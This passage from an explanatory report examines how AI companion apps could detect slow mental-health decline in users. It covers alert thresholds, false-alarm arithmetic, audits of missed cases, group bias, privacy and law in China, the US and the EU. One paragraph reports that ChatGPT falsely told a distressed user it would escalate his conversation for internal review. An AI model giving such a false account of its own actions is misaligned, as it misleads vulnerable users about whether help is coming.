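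The alert state would suit a companion app well, because weak evidence triggers more questions. But those questions cover how each symptom has changed since the previous week, which would not work for Dana. Her mood falls by about 0.1 points a week, so she could truthfully answer "no change" every week from March to June. A monitor for slow decline should ask how she is now and compare her answer with a fixed baseline.

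### The Epic sepsis model

A score can also fail because it is inaccurate in the hospitals that use it. Epic, which supplies electronic health records to many American hospitals, built a proprietary model that estimates each patient's risk of sepsis. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it before independent researchers had published much evidence on its accuracy.

Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. Epic had reported AUCs of 0.76 to 0.83, but the researchers found 0.63, where 0.5 is chance. At the alert threshold they examined, the model missed 67% of patients with sepsis. It flagged 18% of all hospital stays, and only 12% of the flagged patients had sepsis. Of the 2,552 patients with sepsis, it identified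 only 183 who had not received timely antibiotics from their doctors, the group an alert could have helped most.

Epic later overhauled the model. In 2022, Casey Ross reported in the health news outlet STAT that the company had begun advising hospitals to train it on their own patients' data before using it.

Another Michigan study, *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024), suggests why the original model could look better than it was. The model performed well when the researchers counted predictions from the whole hospital stay. Its AUC fell to 0.62 when they counted only predictions made before patients met the criteria for sepsis, and to about chance when they counted only those made before doctors showed signs of suspecting it. The model had probably been relying on tests and treatments that doctors ordered because they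 already suspected sepsis.

A companion provider could make the same mistake if it trained a model to recognise users whom support staff had identified as struggling, and the training data included conversations from after staff had contacted them. The model could learn to recognise the staff's messages, in which case it would look accurate but could not warn anyone early.

### What a companion app lacks

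NEWS2 and the systems from mental health care depend on regular measurement, a known outcome, a trained responder and validation among the people they cover. Companion apps usually have only some of the regular measurement and none of the other three.

On a ward, a nurse measures every patient at least twice a day, and more often as the score rises. An app records sessions automatically, but only when the user opens it. It can ask Dana more questions, but she may choose not to answer them.

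Hospitals also know which patients died or went to intensive care, and the ILIA researchers will know who was admitted. A companion provider doesn't know which users became depressed or lost touch with their friends unless it asks them. Without that information, it can't tell how many of its alerts were right.

The lack of a trained responder is harder to fix. An alert about Omar goes to someone who can examine him and order tests within the hour. In ITAREPS, the alerts went to psychiatrists who already knew the patients, yet more than half did not lead to the planned treatment. Most companion users have no clinician connected to the app, so the app's provider has to decide how it will respond to an alert before setting a threshold.

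Nobody has yet validated a score for deterioration among companion users. A score validated on one app might not work on another, since a roleplay app and a general assistant attract different people and record different behaviour. A major update to the companion could also make an earlier validation unreliable.

### An illustrative two-stage score

The score below illustrates how these ideas could fit together for Dana. Its points and thresholds are guesses, and nobody has validated it.

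Its first stage uses data the app already has. Each week, it averages the past four weeks of data and compares the averages with Dana's baseline from January and February. It measures the differences in standard deviations (SD), which for Dana are 12 minutes for session length, 3 for weekly mentions of friends and 1.2 for mood. The last two values are invented.

| Change from baseline | 0 points | 1 point | 2 points | 3 points |
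|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longer sessions | Under 0.5 SD | 0.5 to under 1 SD | 1 SD or more | – |
| Fewer mentions of friends | Under 0.5 SD | 0.5 to under 1 SD | 1 to under 2 SD | 2 SD or more |
| Lower mood | Under 0.5 SD | 0.5 to under 1 SD | 1 to under 2 SD | 2 SD or more |

A total of 4 starts the second stage, as does a 3 on either of the last two signals, like the single-measure rule in NEWS2. Session length can earn at most 2 points because heavy use alone is not evidence of harm. With her monthly averages, Dana's scores would be:

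| Month | Sessions | Friends | Mood | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| April | 2 | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| May | 2 | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| June | 2 | 3 | 2 | 7 |

She reaches the threshold by the end of April, when her mood has fallen by only about 0.7 points. In the second stage, the app explains why it is asking and gives her the PHQ-8. It also asks how many days that week she saw friends or family and whether she has tried and failed to use the app less.

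| Second-stage result | Response |
|---|---|
| PHQ-8 below 10 and less than 6 points above her first score, with no loss of contact or control | No alert; repeat the questions in four weeks |
| PHQ-8 of 10 or more, a rise of at least 6 points, or a clear loss of contact or control | Alert state: weekly questions about contact and control, the PHQ-8 every two weeks, and an offer of support from a trained person |

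Suppose Dana's PHQ-8 score is 10, up from 6 in January, and she saw friends on one day that week instead of her usual three. The 4-point rise is too small to count as a reliable change, but she has reached the screening cutoff and is seeing less of her friends, so she enters the alert state. If she mentions suicide, the app should respond at once, whatever her score.

The first stage only determines when to ask extra questions, so the app should still give everyone the PHQ-8 at fixed intervals. If Dana stops rating her mood, the app should mark that part of her score as missing instead of giving it 0 points.

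Four weekly counts are also a small sample. If the counts are independent and follow a bell curve, someone whose habits haven't changed would get at least one point for mentions of friends about a fifth of the time. A total of 4 is much less likely to occur by chance, but a two-week holiday with friends could cause it if she hardly wrote about them and talked to the app for longer at night. The second-stage questions should identify most such cases.

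A provider could test the score by calculating it for volunteers for six months without acting on it, while giving all of them the PHQ-8 and a measure of social contact each month. It could set the score's points using data from half the volunteers and check them on the other half. During the test, the provider would still need to respond to anyone whose answers showed they needed help. It would also need to repeat the test after any major update to the companion.

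## False alarms and missed cases

The thresholds in Dana's two-stage score are guesses. To set better ones, a provider has to decide how many false alarms it will accept for each case it catches. The actual ratio depends on the monitor's accuracy and the share of users who get worse, so a method that does well in a study of 41 people can produce mostly false alarms on a large app where few users get worse.

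### One million users

Suppose 1% of an app's million users deteriorate over three months, and the monitor has a sensitivity of 68% and a specificity of 74%, the values Smit and Snippe found for restlessness ratings.

| | Deteriorated | Did not deteriorate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 6,800 | 257,400 | 264,200 |
| Not flagged | 3,200 | 732,600 | 735,800 |
| Total | 10,000 | 990,000 | 1,000,000 |

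The positive predictive value is 6,800 / 264,200, or about 2.6%, which means 38 false alerts for every true one. It was 75% in the restlessness study because more than half of the participants relapsed.

An alert multiplies the odds that a user is deteriorating by sensitivity / (1 − specificity). Here that is 0.68 / 0.26 = 2.6, so odds of 1 to 99 become 2.6 to 99. With a specificity of 99%, the odds would rise 68-fold. The app would send 9,900 false alerts instead of 257,400, and 41% of alerts would be correct. Catching all 10,000 cases would help far less, because if specificity stayed at 74%, only 3.7% of alerts would be correct.

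The next table gives the share of alerts that are correct for other base rates, with sensitivity fixed at 68%.

| Users who deteriorate | Specificity 74% | Specificity 90% | Specificity 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.7% | 6% |
| 1% | 2.6% | 6% | 41% |
| 5% | 12% | 26% | 78% |
| 20% | 40% | 63% | 94% |

### How common the problems are

The 1% figure is an assumption, because nobody has measured how many companion users deteriorate over a few months. The best-known figures on related problems come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025).

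| Possible sign | Share of users active in a week | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |

Unlike the user figure, the message figure for suicide includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts without a plan. Some users appear in more than one row.

ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, so 0.07% meant about 560,000 people, as Platformer calculated. By September 2026 it had over a billion weekly users, according to the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*. If the 0.15% rate for heightened attachment has not changed, at least 1.5 million people a week now show signs of it. OpenAI gave no new rates in *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* still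 used the 0.15% figure.

OpenAI warns that small differences in how it measures such rare events can change these estimates significantly. For example, if a detector wrongly flagged one in every 1,000 unaffected users, those errors would account for about two-thirds of a measured rate of 0.15%.

The figures also give the share of people who showed a sign in a given week, whether or not they were getting worse. Dana, whose messages look harmless, might never be counted. Most people use ChatGPT for practical tasks, so the rates on a dedicated companion app are probably higher.

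In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude. They found signs of severe vulnerability in about one in 300 and severe potential to distort the user's view of reality in fewer than one in 1,000. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, moderate or severe problems seemed to become more common between late 2024 and late 2025, though the researchers could not tell why. They analysed single transcripts, so they could not count the people affected or follow anyone over time.

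Until a provider has measured how common deterioration is among its users, it should check that its alerts would still be worth sending at base rates from 0.1% to 5%.

### False alarms over a year

A monitor that checks users every day has many chances to be wrong. Smit and Snippe's chart had an average run length of 318 days when nothing had changed. If false alarms arrive at a constant rate, the chance that a stable user has had at least one after t days is:

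1 − e^(−t/318)

This gives a 25% chance of at least one false alarm after 90 days, 43% after 180 and 68% after a year. The chart's specificity is therefore 75% over three months but only 32% over a year, so a specificity figure means little without the period it covers.

On the app with 990,000 stable users, this chart would raise about 3,100 false alarms a day. Monitoring more signals would add to them. If the app ran three such charts for each user and their errors were independent, 97% of stable users would get at least one false alarm within a year. Even with a single chart, keeping that share to 1% would require an average run length of about 36,000 days, or about one false alarm per user per century.

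### Trading false alarms for delay

Raising the threshold is the simplest way to reduce false alarms. For the EWMA chart described earlier (λ = 0.1), raising L from 2.4 to about 3.9 would cut false alarms from roughly one a year to one a century, according to a standard approximation. Without random variation, the alarm would come on day 22 instead of day 8 after a sudden rise of 1 SD, and on day 99 instead of day 65 for a drift of 0.01 SD a day.

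The calculation assumes that nights are independent and follow a bell curve. If so, a hundredfold reduction in false alarms seems worth waiting five extra weeks to detect a change. With a correlation of 0.3 between neighbouring nights, however, the chart would raise a false alarm about every five years instead of every century. The higher limit also makes smaller changes harder to detect. If a user's level settled at 0.8 SD above normal, the average would soon pass the old limit of 0.55 but usually stay below the new one of 0.89.

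The Ash text model involves the same trade-off. Tieleman and colleagues published counts of real and estimated PHQ-9 scores by severity band. Based on these counts, raising the model's alert threshold from an estimated score of 10 to 15 would lower its sensitivity for real scores of 10 or more from 92% to 64% and raise its specificity from 64% to about 93%. If one in five companion users scored 10 or more, the share of correct alerts would rise from 39% to 69%. But the new specificity is uncertain because only 83 test users had real scores below 10.

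A persistence rule waits for the signal to last. Suppose a weekly check wrongly flags 5% of stable users and correctly flags 68% of users whose level has shifted. If each week's result is independent, requiring several high weeks in a row has these effects:

| Rule | Stable users flagged within a year | Average wait after a real shift |
|---|---|---|
| One high week | 93% | 1.5 weeks |
| Two in a row | 11% | 3.6 weeks |
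| Three in a row | 0.6% | 6.8 weeks |

In practice, bad weeks cluster. If stable users have a 30% chance of following one high week with another, the two-week rule would flag about 43% of them within a year instead of 11%. A persistence rule works best when the required period is longer than an ordinary rough patch, such as one caused by a deadline or a cold.

The third option is a second test that uses different information. Suppose the app sends the PHQ-8 and a few questions about social contact to all 264,200 users flagged in the first example. If these questions have a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 95%, and their errors are independent of the monitor's, 5,780 true alerts and 12,870 false ones remain. The share of correct alerts rises from 2.6% to 31%, but missed cases also rise, from 3,200 to 4,220.

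If 40% of flagged users ignored the questions, the app would miss about 6,500 of the 10,000 cases. The two tests' errors may not be independent either. A bad month at work could lengthen Dana's sessions and raise her PHQ-8 score, so both tests would flag her even though she had no lasting decline. Even so, a second test is probably the best of these options for slow harms, because a few days' wait for answers matters little when the decline takes months.

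### What each error costs

With 38 false alerts for every true one, alerting does more good than harm only if helping one person outweighs the harm of 38 false alerts. That may be true if the app just briefly asks Dana how she is doing, but alerting is much harder to justify if the app contacts her sister.

Dana can learn from a false alert that a company thinks she is mentally ill when she is not. If the alert also reaches someone she knows, she may have to explain herself, and that person may treat her differently. If there seems to be a serious safety risk, ChatGPT can notify a contact the user has chosen. OpenAI has a trained person review every notification first, aims to do so in under an hour, and acknowledges that a notification may not always reflect what someone is experiencing.

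False alerts can also damage later data. If Dana gets an unwanted offer of help each time she rates her mood at 4, she may start entering 7. She may also stop confiding in the app, which could deprive her of a source of comfort and would leave the monitor with less information.

Reviewers' time is also limited. At ten minutes each, reviewing the 3,100 daily false alarms for every million users would fill about 65 eight-hour shifts. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that cannot keep up with the disturbing messages it is supposed to review. Once there is a backlog, false alarms also delay help for the people who need it.

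The main harm of a missed case is that the decline continues. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes Sophie Rottenberg, who was 29 and looking for work in autumn 2024. She complained of anxiety and poor sleep, which her parents attributed to the job search. By Thanksgiving she was worse and used the word depression for the first time. Before her death she confided suicidal thoughts to ChatGPT, but not to her parents, her therapist or her best friend.

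A monitor that sends no alert can also give false reassurance. The Youth AI Safety Institute, part of the American nonprofit Common Sense Media, tested the parental alerts in ChatGPT's teen mode. Its testers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent, but none of these accounts triggered an alert. Alerts came only for accounts with weeks of conversations on sensitive topics. The 450 test prompts triggered two alerts, according to Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026).

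OpenAI disputes the findings, according to *OpenAI首份青少年报告* (2026), a report by the Chinese news site 凤凰网. OpenAI said that account linking can take several hours to go into effect, so most of the tests may have ended before the alerts were active. Common Sense Media answered that some accounts had been linked long enough and still produced no timely alert.

The institute suspects that the alerts depend on a history of sensitive conversations. If so, they would work for a slow decline but not for a new user in crisis, and a parent who did not know this might take the lack of an alert as a sign that their child was fine.

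A chatbot can also mislead users about whether their reports will be reviewed. In *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis*, Adler (2025) analysed more than a million words of ChatGPT conversations with Allan Brooks, who spent nearly a month believing that the world's fate was in his hands. OpenAI's safety tools repeatedly flag the chatbot's messages in these conversations. When Brooks asked to report what had happened, ChatGPT replied that it would escalate the conversation for internal review, which Adler calls a false promise. A user who believes such a reply may stop looking for help elsewhere.

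### Auditing the unflagged

A provider sees its false alarms when it follows up on alerts, but it will not see missed cases unless it also checks people or conversations that the monitor did not flag. In one of the largest published checks of this kind, *Beyond Simulations*, Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026) audited 20,000 randomly chosen conversations with Slingshot AI's chatbot Ash. Half were from September 2025 and half from December, and all were with users who had agreed to share their data for research. Four of the six researchers work for Slingshot AI.

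Ash has two safeguards. The chatbot is trained to offer crisis resources, and a separate classifier reads the user's messages and displays a banner with sources of help. To look for cases the classifier missed, the researchers had a language model judge each conversation four times for signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm. Two psychologists then reviewed the conversations that the model flagged but the classifier did not, and a third settled disagreements.

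| | September | December |
|---|---|---|
| Judge runs needed for a flag | 1 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| Conversations flagged by the judge | 576 | 224 |
| Of these, missed by the classifier and reviewed | 276 | 68 |
| Confirmed by the psychologists | 45 (16%) | 35 (51%) |
| Confirmed, with no crisis resources given | 3 | 0 |

The classifier missed 80 conversations with signs of risk. Even if every flagged conversation it caught was a true case, it caught at most 85% of the true cases the judge flagged. The chatbot still offered crisis resources in 77 of the 80 missed conversations. The other three involved self-harm without suicidal intent.

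The researchers raised the judge's threshold in December because the September setting had produced more false positives than the clinicians could keep reviewing. The higher threshold cut the clinicians' workload by three-quarters. It seems to have caused few additional missed cases, because none of the three failures in September came from conversations the judge had flagged only once or twice.

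This procedure can't find a case that both the classifier and the judge miss. Stamatis and colleagues therefore also had clinicians read 600 randomly chosen conversations without knowing what the software had found. Six contained signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm. The judge had flagged all six, along with five others, which gives a specificity of 99.2% and a positive predictive value of 55%. The chatbot had offered crisis resources in all six.

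When a random sample contains no failures, the upper 95% limit on the failure rate is about 3 divided by the sample size (the "rule of three"). For 600 conversations, the limit is 0.5%, but that is a share of all conversations, and nearly all of them involved no risk. With only six risky conversations, the judge's true sensitivity could be as low as 54%, and the chatbot's rate of offering help is just as uncertain.

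The audit also covered only self-harm and suicide in single conversations. An audit for slow decline would have to sample people instead, give them the PHQ-8 and ask about their social contact. In the million-user example, only about 4 in 1,000 unflagged users are missed cases. A provider that questioned 1,000 unflagged users and found no missed cases could still have missed about 2,200 people.

The provider can find more missed cases by sampling more heavily from users who came close to an alert. Suppose 60,000 of the 735,800 unflagged users were just below the threshold. The provider questions 2,000 of them and finds 40 missed cases, then questions 2,000 of the rest and finds 6. Each case found in the first group represents 30 missed cases and each in the second about 338, so the estimated total is about 3,200. A simple random sample of 4,000 would have included only about 17 cases, too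 few for a precise estimate. Either audit would still undercount if people who were unwell were less likely to answer.

### Unequal errors between groups

An average error rate can hide a much higher one in a smaller group. Suppose a monitor has a sensitivity of 68% for 900,000 users and 40% for the other 100,000. Its overall sensitivity is about 65%, close to that of the larger group, but it misses 60% of the deteriorating users in the smaller group.

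The clearest evidence of such a gap comes from the Facebook study, in which a model trained on White users predicted depression much better for White users than for Black users. *Large language models for depression prediction* (Wang, 2024) reproduces the study's full results, which are correlations between predicted and reported depression.

| Model trained on | Tested on White users | Tested on Black users |
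|---|---|---|
| White users' posts | 0.39 | 0.13 |
| Black users' posts | 0.20 | 0.13 |

Training a model on Black users' posts did not improve its predictions for Black users, so collecting more varied data may not be enough for a provider to fix the problem. One reason may be that common markers of depression do not work equally well for everyone. *Depressive Symptoms Are Associated with Linguistic Features* reports that frequent use of the word "I" was associated with depression in White people but not in Black people.

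The setting may also explain part of the gap. De Freitas (2024), in *Do “Black individuals” really display no linguistic markers of depression?*, points out that Facebook posts are public, and that people who expect prejudice may show signs of mental illness only in private. Conversations with an AI companion are more private, so the gap could be smaller there.

Evidence from other settings is mixed on whether models detect depression equally well across demographic groups. Junias, Kini and Chaspari (2025), in *Assessing Algorithmic Bias in Language-Based Depression Detection*, tested models on interview transcripts. With an older type of model, sensitivity differed by 25 percentage points between African American and White participants. GPT-4o-mini was more accurate overall and narrowed the gap between men and women, but racial disparities remained, and neither more examples nor instructions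 to be fair effectively reduced them. Few of the participants had depression, including only three Hispanic people, so the size of these gaps is very uncertain. *Cross-Demographic Portability of Deep NLP-Based Depression Models* (2024) reports that another model performed about as well for each ethnic group as it did overall, though somewhat worse for Hispanic people.

Comparing people with their own baselines removes constant errors, but if the estimates barely respond to a person's depression, the chart will stay nearly flat as that person gets worse. Assuming the estimates are right on average, a real difference of 10 points would appear as about 1.5 points with a correlation of 0.39, and about 0.2 points with a correlation of 0.13.

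A provider therefore needs to measure sensitivity and false alarms separately for each large group of users, and to sample smaller groups more heavily. A random sample of 600 conversations, like the one from Ash, would include about 60 from a group that makes up 10% of users, and probably no more than one of those would show any sign of risk.

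## Privacy, consent and legal duties

To see that Dana has changed since January, a provider has to keep some record of her use that month, link it to her later use and interpret both. This produces a running estimate of her mental health that she may never have asked for and no clinician has checked.

Some providers already store users' conversations. TechSpot's *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats* (2026) reports that people talk to Character.AI's characters for weeks or months, and that the company keeps every exchange on its servers. Many users want this because they want a companion that remembers them. Monitoring adds an interpretation of what they wrote. A stored message about a tiring day reveals little, but anyone who obtains a depression score attached to a user's account learns that the user was probably unwell, without reading any messages.

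### Ways to keep less data

A provider can reduce this risk in several ways, and each costs some accuracy.

| Design | What the provider holds | Main cost in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Processing on the phone | Nothing, or only alerts | Smaller models, and no count of missed cases |
| Weekly scores instead of text | A few numbers per week | No rescoring of old weeks with a better detector |
| Short retention | Recent data only | Slow drifts become invisible without a stored baseline |
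| Aggregate-only analysis | Totals for groups of users | No individual alerts |
| Opt-in | Data on people who agree | No check on people who decline |
| Users see their own trend | The same data as before | Users may change how they answer |

Keeping weekly scores is probably the best compromise between privacy and later analysis. To update the EWMA chart of Dana's minutes, a program needs only tonight's session length, last night's running average, and the average and standard deviation (SD) from her baseline period. It could delete each session length the next morning and still raise exactly the same alarms. If it also keeps weekly scores, an analyst can later estimate when a change began, and half a year of scores fills only 26 short rows.

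Without the text, though, replacing a detector is harder. In mid-May, the detector in the earlier example flagged 17% of Dana's messages. A replacement that catches 90% of real cases and wrongly flags 8% of other messages would have flagged 21%, so the switch alone would make Dana appear to be getting worse. The provider can limit this problem by running both detectors on new messages for a month or two and adjusting for the difference. But nobody can check Dana's March score against her messages if she disputes it.

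Short retention is more damaging because a baseline taken only from recent data, like the 28-day baseline described earlier, follows a slow drift upwards. To catch a drift of 0.01 SD a day with such a baseline, the provider would have to keep about 110 days of data, so it would miss the drift even with a 90-day retention limit. The provider can avoid this by keeping the average and SD from the baseline period and deleting the rest of the data on schedule.

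Processing on the phone keeps the scores away from the company, but it protects privacy less if the company stores the conversations anyway. A phone must also run a smaller language model, which will probably make more mistakes. Dana may lose her baseline when she buys a new phone. The company could still help the phone adjust for updates by sending every user the typical change in session length, but the company couldn't count the cases its monitor misses unless volunteers shared their results.

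### Aggregate statistics and differential privacy

A company can find out whether its product harms people without knowing who they are. Suppose it gives an update to a random half of its million users, and the update lowers mood by 1 SD in 1% of them. Average mood in that half falls by 0.01 SD. The standard error of the difference between the halves is about 0.002 SD, so the company can detect the harm and withdraw the update.

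Averages can still expose individuals, for instance when a group is very small. Differential privacy is a mathematical guarantee against this. It requires that any published result be almost equally likely whatever one person's data are:

P(result with Dana's real data) ≤ e^ε × P(result with any other data in her place)

A smaller ε gives stronger protection. The usual way to meet the guarantee for a count is to add random noise with a standard deviation of about 1.4/ε. If the company uses ε = 0.1 to publish a weekly count of users above their alarm limit, the noise has a standard deviation of about 14 people. That hardly matters if an update raises the count from 50,000 to 52,000.

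Repeated publication weakens the protection because the values of ε add up. Fifty-two weekly counts at 0.1 each would total 5.2. To keep the total for the year at 0.1, the company would have to raise the noise to about 735 people a week, still well below the increase of 2,000.

The same guarantee rules out a useful alert about Dana, because an alert has to depend on her data. If 5% of stable users get an alert and ε is 0.1, the formula allows at most 5% × e^0.1, or 5.5%, of deteriorating users to get one. A monitor with 68% sensitivity and 99% specificity would need an ε of at least 4.2 for each alert, which is very weak protection. This limit applies to results that other people can see, so Dana's phone can still warn her privately.

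Aggregate analysis also can't help people whose decline has nothing to do with the product. If Dana is getting worse because of a break-up, the company's average across users could show no sign of harm, and the company would not alert her.

### Consent and the interviews with people with psychosis

An opt-in monitor respects the wishes of people who don't want an inferred health record, but it may miss many of those who need help. In the earlier example, 10,000 of a million users deteriorate. If 30% of all users opt in and the monitor has a sensitivity of 68%, it catches 2,040 of them. If deteriorating users are only half as likely as users overall to opt in, it catches 1,020.

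There is little evidence on what companion users would agree to. The closest evidence comes from people with psychosis, for whom researchers are building systems that predict relapse. Eisner, Ball and colleagues (2026) interviewed 58 people in six areas of the UK for *Views of People With Psychosis About Algorithm-Based Relapse Prediction and Data Sharing*. The interviewers described a planned system that would combine phone questionnaires with sensor data and alert the user, the clinical team or both.

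Almost all participants agreed that using such a system should be a choice, and they clearly opposed making care depend on it. Some worried that clinicians would label a refusal as non-compliance. More people were willing than unwilling to share alerts with their clinicians, though several would do so only if they were alerted too. Participants wanted relatives to be alerted only if the user consented and was on good terms with them. One man thought that alerts about his low mood could frighten his wife.

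They worried about both false alarms and missed relapses. A false alarm might make someone expect a relapse and become ill from the stress. Some feared that clinicians would overreact by raising their medication or sending them back to hospital. This fear often came from earlier coercive treatment. People who expected a phone call from someone they trusted were much less troubled, because they could explain that they were fine. Several therefore considered false alarms less serious than missed relapses, which could give false reassurance and delay help until the person no longer wanted it.

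Participants wanted to know the system's sensitivity and specificity before they agreed to use it. They tolerated early mistakes but expected improvement, and they wanted staff to admit errors promptly and apologise. One person would take part only if wrong predictions did not stay on the record for long. A provider should therefore let Dana have a false alert deleted, along with any score that depends on it.

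People disagreed about whether they wanted to receive alerts themselves. Many welcomed a prompt to look after their health, since they might be the last to notice their own decline. Others expected an alert to make them panic, or wanted a clinician or relative to tell them instead. A provider should therefore ask each user in advance how they want to hear about a possible problem.

These were opinions about a hypothetical system, and people may react differently to a real alert. All the participants were in contact with mental health services, so they could imagine a nurse who knew them checking whether the prediction was right, but Dana has no such person. One participant wanted additional outside oversight if a private company ran the system, as one always would with a commercial companion app.

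If Dana's app asks for her consent, it should tell her what it will infer, who will see the result and how often alerts are wrong. The app should work the same if she refuses. It should ask again every few months, because she would have agreed in January, when there was nothing to find. Showing her the trend would let her correct it, for example by marking the week she spent with her parents, but she might then start rating her mood with the chart in mind.

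### China's rules on dependence

China's Interim Measures on human-like AI services, which took effect on 15 July 2026, come closest to a legal duty to detect dependence. They cover services that simulate a person and provide continuous emotional interaction, but exclude customer service, work assistants and similar tools. The draft, published in *国家互联网信息办公室关于《人工智能拟人化互动服务管理暂行办法(征求意见稿)》公开征求意见的通知* (Cyberspace Administration of China, 2025), went further than the final text. *China Rolls Out Interim Regulations on AI Human-Like Interaction Services* (Geopolitechs, 2026) translates the final text in full.

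| Subject | Draft, December 2025 | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Finding dependence | Providers must assess users' emotions and how dependent they are | Providers must be able to warn of the risk of overdependence |
| Response to overdependence | Intervene as necessary, and remind the user that the content is AI-generated | Remind the user that the content is AI-generated |
| Two hours of continuous use | Remind the user to pause | Remind the user to watch the time |
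| Clear suicidal intent | A person takes over the conversation and the provider contacts a guardian or emergency contact | The provider gives help and contacts a guardian or emergency contact |
| Training models on conversations | Separate consent for all interaction data | Separate consent for sensitive personal information |

The final text no longer tells providers to assess how dependent each user is. A provider must remind a user only when it "discovers" signs of overdependence or addiction, a condition that also appears in City-Yuwa's Japanese translation, *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026). A provider could argue that it does not have to look for these signs. But it must also be able to warn of overdependence and must promptly identify safety risks to users, which is hard to do without some form of detection. The state news agency Xinhua (2026) describes the rules as requiring platforms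 to detect emotional distress and limit excessive use. It therefore remains unclear how far a provider must go to find slow-growing dependence.

The required response would do little for Dana. She already knows her companion is a program, and the two-hour reminder would rarely appear because her sessions average 82 minutes in June.

The measures also protect the data that detection would use. Providers must encrypt conversations, control access to them and let users copy or delete them. They may share conversations with third parties only if the user expressly consents or the law provides otherwise. A service with at least a million registered users or 100,000 monthly users must submit a safety assessment that covers how long people use it and how it handles emergencies. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) puts the maximum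 fine at about $30,000, for violations that harm someone's life or health. Authorities can also order a provider to stop the service, which is a much stronger threat to a large company than the fine.

A technical standard may eventually settle what counts as emotional interaction. Singer and Sheehan (2026), in *China Is Worried About AI Companions. Here’s What It’s Doing About Them*, describe a proposal that the legal scholar Hong Yanqing made while the measures were still a draft. The rules would apply to a system that meets at least two of three conditions: it actively recognises emotions, the results affect its replies, or it has a structured empathetic style. An empathetic chatbot could therefore come under the rules because its developer added emotion recognition to protect users, which would give some companies a reason not to add it.

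### American and European law

California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, requires companion chatbot operators to have a protocol for suicidal thoughts and self-harm that includes referring users to crisis services. If an operator knows that a user is a minor, it must remind them at least every three hours to take a break and that the chatbot isn't human. From July 2027, operators must report each year how many crisis referrals they made, without identifying anyone. Users injured by a violation can sue. Singer and Sheehan contrast this reliance on lawsuits with China's reliance on a central regulator.

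New York's companion law, in force since November 2025, also requires a protocol for suicidal thoughts and self-harm. Operators must remind users of all ages that they aren't talking to a human, at the start of a conversation and at least every three hours if it runs long. The state's attorney general enforces the law. Neither law requires operators to compare a user with their own past, so an operator could comply with both and never notice Dana's decline.

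According to AiSeek's *42 state AGs move to block sale* (2026), chatbot safety laws in several states take effect on 1 January 2027. A 2025 Utah law restricts the sale and sharing of what users tell mental health chatbots, though it may not cover ordinary companions. An Illinois law from the same year bars licensed therapists from letting AI detect their clients' emotions or mental states.

HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, applies to healthcare providers, insurers and their contractors, so it normally doesn't cover a companion app. Washington State's My Health My Data Act fills part of this gap. It covers health information that a company infers from other data, and requires consent to collect it for any purpose beyond providing the service the person asked for. Whether monitoring is part of that service would depend on what Dana signed up for, which is another reason to ask her separately.

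The EU's stricter General Data Protection Regulation generally bars companies from processing data about a person's health without explicit consent or another specific legal ground. In 2022 the EU's highest court held that this protection extends to sensitive facts that someone can infer from ordinary data. A weekly depression estimate would almost certainly qualify, even if software derived it only from session times. The regulation makes an exception for protecting someone's life, but only when the person is unable to consent, so it would not justify months of routine monitoring.

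The EU's AI Act has separate rules on emotion recognition, which it defines as inferring emotions or intentions from biometric data such as a face or voice. That definition covers analysing Dana's tone in voice mode but not her typed messages. The Act bans emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety reasons, and companies that use it elsewhere must tell people. Since 2 August 2026, companion providers have also had to disclose that their chatbots aren't human (Duball, *China's regulation on AI companions takes force*).

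### The sale of Character.AI and other secondary uses

Records that a provider creates to protect users can later serve other purposes. Character.AI's bankruptcy is one example. In November 2026, attorneys general from 41 states and the District of Columbia opposed the sale of its user data, according to *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data* (Giella, 2026). More than 2.1 million of the accounts were registered to minors, according to *Attorney General Bonta Opposes Asset Sale of Character.AI Amid Child Safety Concerns* (California Attorney General, 2026).

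Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Sale* (2026) reports that, according to the attorneys general, the data linked each chat to a user's profile and included risk scores that the company had given to users it flagged. It adds that the company had told users in its privacy policy that it did not sell personal information. The attorneys general did not explain how the company calculated the scores, but a monitor for slow decline would produce the same kind of score.

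*Character.AI 'promised users they would never sell' data, AGs say* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the buyer, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, was set up a day before Character.AI picked it as a bidder. *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent* (Rijo, 2026) describes the contract the two companies signed on 16 November, which called for a court order that would let the chats move without further consent and shield the buyer from liability for earlier conversations. Character.AI's privacy promises would end when the sale closed, and the buyer made no contractual commitments on privacy or safety for the period afterwards.

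The same buyer won the auction with a bid of more than $32 million. Dent (2026) calls the buyer a "mystery company" in *Character.AI reaches a deal to sell what's left of its brand*. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*, the seller denies that it is selling user data to a data buyer. It says that user information will move with the platform so that people can keep their accounts and chat histories, and that no accounts or data of under-18 users will transfer. The buyer has publicly committed to maintaining high privacy standards. As of 5 December, the sale still needed court approval, with a hearing due on 7 and 8 December.

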